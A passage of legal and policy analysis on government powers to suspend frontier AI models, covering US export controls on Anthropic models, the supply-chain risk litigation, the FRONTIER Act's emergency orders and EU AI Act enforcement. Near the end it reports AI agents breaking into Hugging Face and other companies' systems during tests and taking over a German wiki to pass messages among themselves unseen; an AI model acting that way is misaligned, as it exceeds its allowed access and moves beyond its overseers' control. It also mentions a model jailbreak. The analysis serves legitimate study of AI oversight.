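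BIS had long treated this kind of access as outside its control. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, suggests that its drafters thought BIS lacked that power.

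Commerce's best argument probably relies on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it may amount to releasing it. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of slow reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

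The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which Harvard Law Review also discusses. A single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The answer would clearly have been released, because the user receives it. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

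Commerce had a stronger legal case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the model weights, and giving a foreign national access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Yet the foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5.

Commerce had a more regular option than a private letter. BIS can place newly controlled items in a published holding category, 0Y521, and Mayer Brown suggests that it could use this category to announce which technical features of a model concern the government. Every developer would then work from the same description. The Biden administration had published a rule creating a category for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Anthropic had no entry on the list to consult when Fable 5 came out a year later.

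### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June an Anthropic customer brought these questions to the federal district court in Washington. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government and asked the judge to cancel the order. Its complaint, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform. The company also had employees in Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, that access to a model is not a release of technology, and that the models and their answers count as "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some sanctions.

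Export controls are hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that American courts normally use to review agencies. A company has to show that Commerce did something more serious than weigh the evidence badly or give poor reasons, such as breach the Constitution or issue an order that Congress never authorised.

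No judge ruled on the merits. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce has therefore never had to defend its reading of "export" before a judge and can use it again in its next letter.

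### The supply chain designation

Courts have examined another 2026 sanction against Anthropic much more fully. It came from the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and concerned government purchasing. Like the Commerce letter, it applied to a single company without a prior hearing.

The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that label, according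 to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth relied on two statutes, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
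| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Effect of skipped procedures | Helped make the designation unlawful | Harmless |
| Designation in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an official who was then negotiating the disputed contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The department's own regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the department completed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides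 were "very close" to a deal.

Lin's ruling also shows what a hearing could have caught. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access its models once they run on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers later dropped the claim. Lin concluded that officials should have told Anthropic their concerns beforehand, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. She accepted that a real emergency can justify hearing the company afterwards. The jailbreak of Fable 5 might have qualified as an emergency, but Anthropic would still have been entitled to see the case against it soon after the shutdown.

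The remedy depended on the kind of error. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors in the government's listing of Hesai as a Chinese military company, so it sent the decision back and left the listing in force. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a risk, and that repeating the procedure could not fix this. An arbiter that breaks only its procedural rules may therefore keep its sanction in place while it completes the steps it missed.

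In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the other designation was lawful. The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that a supplier may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the Act as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that national security is a reason to read the Act in the government's favour where it is ambiguous. A published rule restrains officials much less if judges read its ambiguities that way.

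The judges also disagreed about procedure. The majority treated the department's failure to give the required notice as harmless, because Anthropic eventually responded and the department did not change its mind. It also accepted that the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had rejected the harmless-error argument because an official with fuller information might have decided differently. Her reasoning is stronger. Officials who have already announced a sanction have strong reason to stand by it, so their refusal to reconsider is weak evidence of what they would have decided with the same facts beforehand.

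Unless a judge grants interim relief, even expedited review is too slow to help a developer whose model is off the market for a few weeks. Lin suspended the first designation within three weeks of the lawsuit. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second while the case went on, describing the cost as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court expedited the case, but its judgment still came 200 days after Anthropic filed, about eleven times as long as the controls on Fable 5 had lasted.

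Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless and until it reverses this ruling, defense contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the department if the department tells them to.

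## Emergency orders under a published procedure: the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925) pending in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model under a procedure that developers could read in advance. The Secretary would have to give reasons, meet deadlines and let each order expire unless there were grounds to renew it. But most challenges could not reach a court until the Secretary had issued a final order, and the Secretary would not be required to act at all.

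Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, three weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. It went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan has since started rewriting the bill. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress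 convenes.

### What the Secretary has to find

Under the July text, the Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using a particular model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

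- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than one might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself can be years away. If a model could help someone develop a pathogen over the next two years, the definition, read literally, lets the Secretary suspend the model today. The definition also sets no minimum probability. Even with the fixed figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the Secretary still has to judge what is foreseeable and material.

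It is unclear whether Anthropic's main defence in June, that other public models could find the same software flaws, would have succeeded under this definition. The weapons clause covers only help that is not publicly available, which favours Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model.

If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the bill requires the Secretary to apply them before making a finding and attach the results. A Secretary who has published no methods can skip this step. This gives the Secretary a good reason not to publish any, since doing so creates extra work and gives developers another ground for challenge. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within 180 days of enactment, the bill's deadline for several other sets of rules.

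The emergency power is also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise this threshold but not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, recommends the reverse. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models below the threshold, and the Secretary would have no emergency power over them.

### What an order has to contain

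An order must name the developer and the model, and describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the danger. It must also state the restrictions, the time allowed for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order, and describe any fix the developer could make to remove the danger. A developer would therefore know what to do next, which Anthropic did not learn from the letter it received in June.

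The Secretary can restrict a model without shutting it down. An order may apply to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could bar a model from cybersecurity work until its developer fixed a jailbreak, while still letting hospitals use it for everything else.

Developers could not easily avoid an order by changing the model slightly, because the order also covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helps them continue.

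### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the danger. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing when serving the order, and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons.

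An example shows how long this could take if both sides used nearly all the time available.

| Date | Days since service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer applied on 11 March |
| 12 April | 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, and ordinary court review opens |
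| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
| 11 July | 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order lapses at the 45-day limit or seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first, so a quick hearing shortens it. If the developer applied on 3 March and the Secretary decided on 20 March, the order would lapse on 27 March unless a final order replaced it.

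A Secretary who misses the deadlines loses the order. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and only after deciding any hearing the developer requested in time. In the example, the Secretary has five days after the 10 April decision to issue the final order. Otherwise the suspension ends, and the Secretary cannot impose another provisional order without materially different facts. This is a strong remedy for an arbiter breaking its own rules, because the developer does not need a judge to enforce it.

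But materially different facts may be easy to find. Developers update their models often and users keep discovering jailbreaks, so a determined Secretary could probably justify a second provisional order soon after the first.

The Secretary may also renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, for as long as the danger lasts. In the example, a first renewal could run until 9 October. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge it in court. A fixed limit on renewals would protect developers better, but it could end an order while the model could still help build a biological weapon. Congress could instead require an independent adjudicator to approve every renewal after the first.

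The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the stated criteria are met or the danger has passed. A developer that repairs its model quickly will probably find this more useful than the hearing, which can take a month.

### A hearing before the Secretary's own officer

At the hearing, the developer may see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In June, Anthropic could have used such a hearing to examine the evidence behind Amazon's warning, and officials would have had to show that the jailbreak exposed more than a few minor bugs, which was the central factual dispute.

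The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the phrase to mean information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. That standard may suit the first few weeks of an emergency, but it is harder to justify for a suspension lasting months.

A bigger weakness is that the Secretary decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses that officer. The bill does not require the officer to have technical knowledge or to have stayed out of the decision to issue the order.

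The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who cannot block an order. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the post requires no Senate confirmation and has no fixed term or funding.

Congress would learn of an order sooner than the public. The Secretary would have to send a copy to four congressional committees within three days, tell them within a week how each order ended, and report to them twice a year. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders. A model could therefore be unavailable for 45 days, and the government might never publicly explain why.

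### When a court can step in

No court may review or pause a provisional order before the Secretary has issued a final one. If the provisional order lapses without a final order, ordinary review never becomes available. A developer that lost six weeks of business to a baseless order could not get a ruling that the evidence was inadequate.

Skipping the hearing might get a developer into court sooner. In the example, the Secretary could issue a final order on 12 March if the developer had not applied for one by 11 March. But the Secretary could also wait until mid-April or let the order lapse, so the developer might give up its hearing without reaching court any sooner.

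The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. This clearly covers an argument that Congress could not give the Secretary this power. It is less clear whether it covers a complaint that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a developer for its opinions, which is close to the claim that Anthropic won against the Defense Department in California. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that a statute can bar constitutional claims only if Congress is explicit, so a judge might well hear the complaint anyway. But the developer would first have to argue that the court could hear it, and its model would already be offline.

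The federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to a final order. It must set a schedule within 10 days of a suit being filed and may cancel an order that is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Export-control decisions are exempt from most court review of this kind, so the Act would give developers more protection than export controls do.

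The bill requires judges to act quickly but sets no deadline for a ruling, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. If the developer in the example sued on 12 April and waited 200 days, as long as Anthropic waited for the D.C. Circuit's ruling on its supply chain designation, the ruling would come on 29 October, when the order could already be in its second renewal.

Each violation of an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

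### A power that nobody has to use

Section 8 restricts how the Secretary may stop a model but never requires the Secretary to stop one, even when a danger appears. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger passes, and must give written reasons for imposing an order, lifting it or refusing to lift it. The Secretary can decline to impose an order without giving reasons.

This leaves Kydland and Prescott's problem largely unsolved. The Secretary could still decline to act against an unsafe model because people rely on it, and developers who expected this would have less reason to pay for safeguards.

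The bill makes one kind of warning compulsory. The largest developers must hire private verifiers, who have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this requirement covers about five companies. Smaller frontier developers report incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass the reports on. Congress could strengthen the verifiers' warnings with a small change, by requiring the Secretary to answer each one in writing within a few days and explain any decision not to act.

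Another flaw in the bill, according to the same commentary, is that it grants no investigative powers, such as subpoenas. This criticism is overstated for the largest developers, because the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment of them at any time and read the unredacted results. For a smaller developer, though, officials would depend mostly on what the company chose to tell them.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verifiers, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A smaller sanction like this may be more credible, because customers lose little when a developer has to add a safeguard, and the Secretary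 would therefore have less reason to back down.

### Whether it would have stopped the June letter

The bill makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official issued an order for that reason under any other law, it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

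This clause probably would not have stopped the letter that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the clause applies only to restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Commerce had cited its powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, so it could have argued that section 8 did not apply.

Anthropic would have had a reasonable counterargument. The clause covers any action taken "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials had publicly justified the controls by citing the model's hacking abilities. But for the clause to apply, Anthropic would have needed to show that those officials feared dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage.

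Perversely, this means an official who fears a catastrophe must give reasons, hold a hearing and let the order expire, while one with a lesser worry can still send a private letter. A better clause would cover any order that restricts a frontier model because of its capabilities, whatever law the official cites. Congress would need to exempt ordinary export controls, such as those on sending model weights abroad.

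An exclusivity clause would also do little about informal pressure. In June another developer limited its release after the government asked it to. Declaring such a request unenforceable would change nothing, because the developer was never legally required to agree.

If Commerce had used section 8, a provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, well beyond the 18 days that the actual controls lasted. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have waited until 12 July to decide. An application to lift the order would have required an answer sooner, by 26 June.

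Under section 8, Anthropic would have known the basis for the order and the conditions for ending it. When the Secretary lifted the order, the public would also have received a written explanation, which Commerce never gave. But section 8 would have been worse than the private letter in one respect, because the courts would still have been closed to the statutory arguments of Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June.

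### In-house judges after *Jarkesy* and *Slaughter*

Congress could make the hearing more independent by giving it to a specialised tribunal or commission. Recent Supreme Court decisions limit both options.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission's practice of trying fraud cases before its own judges. The commission had ordered hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The majority reasoned that courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish or deter, and that the accusation closely resembled fraud claims that juries had long heard.

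Section 8 mostly avoids this problem, because the Attorney General must go to a federal court to collect penalties. The Secretary's hearing officer decides only whether the evidence supports a suspension. A suspension is meant to prevent harm and resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. An AI tribunal that could itself fine developers for careless testing would be much more vulnerable, since juries have long decided claims of negligence.

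One remaining difficulty is that a developer in a penalty case may not argue that a final order was unjustified, so a jury could decide only whether the developer had disobeyed it.

*Trump v. Slaughter* arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in 2025. A statute let the President remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. Congress could still create an AI commission with several members, expert staff and a duty to publish reasons, but its members would know that the President could dismiss them for an unwelcome decision.

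The commentary concludes that establishing such a body by statute is about the only way Congress can still make it durable. It cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major computer intrusions. A departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025 while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of telecom companies. A statute would have protected the board from that memo, but it would not have protected its members from dismissal. Federal judges, who serve for life, are therefore the most independent adjudicators Congress can use.

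### Other ways to stop a model

A leaked draft bill by Anthropic would involve those judges from the start by having Commerce ask a court to block a model. The government would have to persuade someone outside the administration before the model went offline. A fair objection is that a judge may know little about AI and have little time to learn in an emergency. Speed is a smaller problem than it seems, because federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. A court could use a similar order to stop a model on the first day and hear both sides within two weeks.

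In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei set out principles for legislation that include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply without any finding of danger, so it would not depend on officials' willingness to impose it, though they would still need to define "much stronger". David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had blamed Anthropic for the June controls, called the plan "regulatory capture". Helping to write rules for its own industry does give Anthropic a chance to favour requirements that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

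Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require a review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to each new or substantially modified model. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Officials should find it easier to be strict before anyone relies on the model.

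If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. That protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The agency would itself need a lot of capacity, because every substantial modification would start another review.

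Hashim and colleagues describe two other bills that rely on checks before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without most of the new means of judging whether to do so.

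The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the Homeland Security Department power to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum in section 8. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill might not have covered it. Section 8 does cover models that a developer uses only internally, but the Secretary would still have had to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

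## The European Commission's powers over AI model providers

The European Union already has many of the powers that the American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to question AI companies, test their models, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the European market and impose fines. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of this work but cannot impose fines itself. By early December, the Commission had sent many questions but had opened no formal case against a frontier developer.

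### The powers, from questions to withdrawal

The AI Act regulates "providers", meaning developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

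Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand any information it needs to check a provider's compliance, and each request must give its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or have independent experts do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts.

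*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can request the same access that a provider's own employees have, including to the model weights. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the provider cannot collect the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

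Under Article 93 the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Yet withdrawal, the harshest measure, has the vaguest condition, which is that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate, so judges would probably want strong evidence before upholding a recall, but a provider cannot tell from the Act what that evidence would be.

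Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim, but the second has some merit, because the Act's penalty for a provider that refuses to withdraw a model is a fine.

Article 101 caps that fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion, for example, could owe up to €1.2 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. A company that earns far more than 3% of its turnover from one model might still find paying the fine cheaper than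 withdrawing the model, at least until the Commission fined the company again.

### A case as a provider meets it

Most cases will probably start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. In a more formal "structured dialogue", the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can fix a problem within weeks, but it produces no ruling on what the law required, so other providers learn little from it.

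If talks fail, the Commission may open proceedings that can lead to a fine, but it is never required to. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and the Commission must hear a complainant's views before it closes a case that the complaint started. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the evidence and reply in writing, with a limit of 50 pages plus supporting documents.

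| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider answers questions or gives access to a model | Set by the Commission each time |
| Provider replies to preliminary findings | Set by the Commission, at least 21 days |
| Provider's outside advisers ask for a version of a document that they can show their client | One week after they get access |
| Company objects when the Commission plans to disclose information it calls secret | One week |
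| Commission decides the case | None |
| Commission imposes a fine | Five years after the conduct ends, restarting with each investigative step, normally up to ten |
| Commission collects a fine | Five years after the decision becomes final |

The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The limits are still lopsided, because the Commission could spend two years on its findings and then give the provider three weeks to answer them.

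Access to the evidence also has two levels. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the rest of the file, except the Commission's internal papers, and they may not pass on what they read. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but outside experts may miss a testing error that the provider's engineers would notice at once.

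After the decision, the provider has two months to sue in the EU's General Court, and it can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. For other measures, such as a withdrawal, they review only whether the Commission acted lawfully. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

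### Urgent orders

The procedure regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening any case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can keep a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

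Article 94 of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. In an emergency the authority may act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

The regulation sets no expiry date for an interim order and no deadline for the Commission to open a case after issuing one. EU competition law, which has a similar power, requires each interim order to run for a specified period, after which the Commission has to justify a renewal. The American emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act also has expiry dates. Without an expiry date, an order could block a provider's model for months on evidence that the Commission had examined only briefly.

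There is also some doubt about whether the power to issue interim orders is valid. The articles of the Act on information requests, evaluations, measures and fines do not mention such orders. The Commission added them in the procedure regulation, which Article 101 authorises it to adopt to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A provider could argue that a power to block a model is neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim order only uses that power sooner. The first interim order will probably lead to a lawsuit over the regulation as well as the model.

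### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Many of the Act's duties are standards in Kaplow's sense, meaning that their content is decided later. For example, a provider must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes some of these duties more specific. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

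The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines that providers can plan around. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The same article describes a case to which neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The deadlines use damage as a measure of seriousness, which was a poor measure here because AI acting outside human control is one of the dangers the Act is meant to address. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when.

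The Code also leaves the hardest question, how much systemic risk to accept, to the companies. Each signatory sets its own limit in a safety framework that it writes itself. The Commission can hold the signatory to that framework, which makes enforcement more predictable for the signatory, but two companies can promise quite different levels of safety.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the provider may face more requests for information and model access. Once the EU has adopted formal technical standards, a provider that follows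 them will be legally presumed to comply.

Signing also helps a company because the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The Code is legally voluntary, but a company that ignores it loses a good deal of certainty.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its powers just as it faced its first serious test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic said its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had told the Commission before the news became public, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

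In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission named no recipients until October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told dpa that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

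The Commission asked more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the agents on the German wiki.

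On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still its position on 6 December.

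### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

The companies may have a complete defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. The defence is weaker for any model that was already on the market when the test took place, because the exemption covers only activity before that point in a model's life.

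Officials and people close to the inquiries have suggested three ways around the exemption:

- The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market.
- A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.
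- Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Under the first theory, developers would owe the full set of duties for models that nobody outside the company can use, while under the second they would owe nothing until something went wrong.

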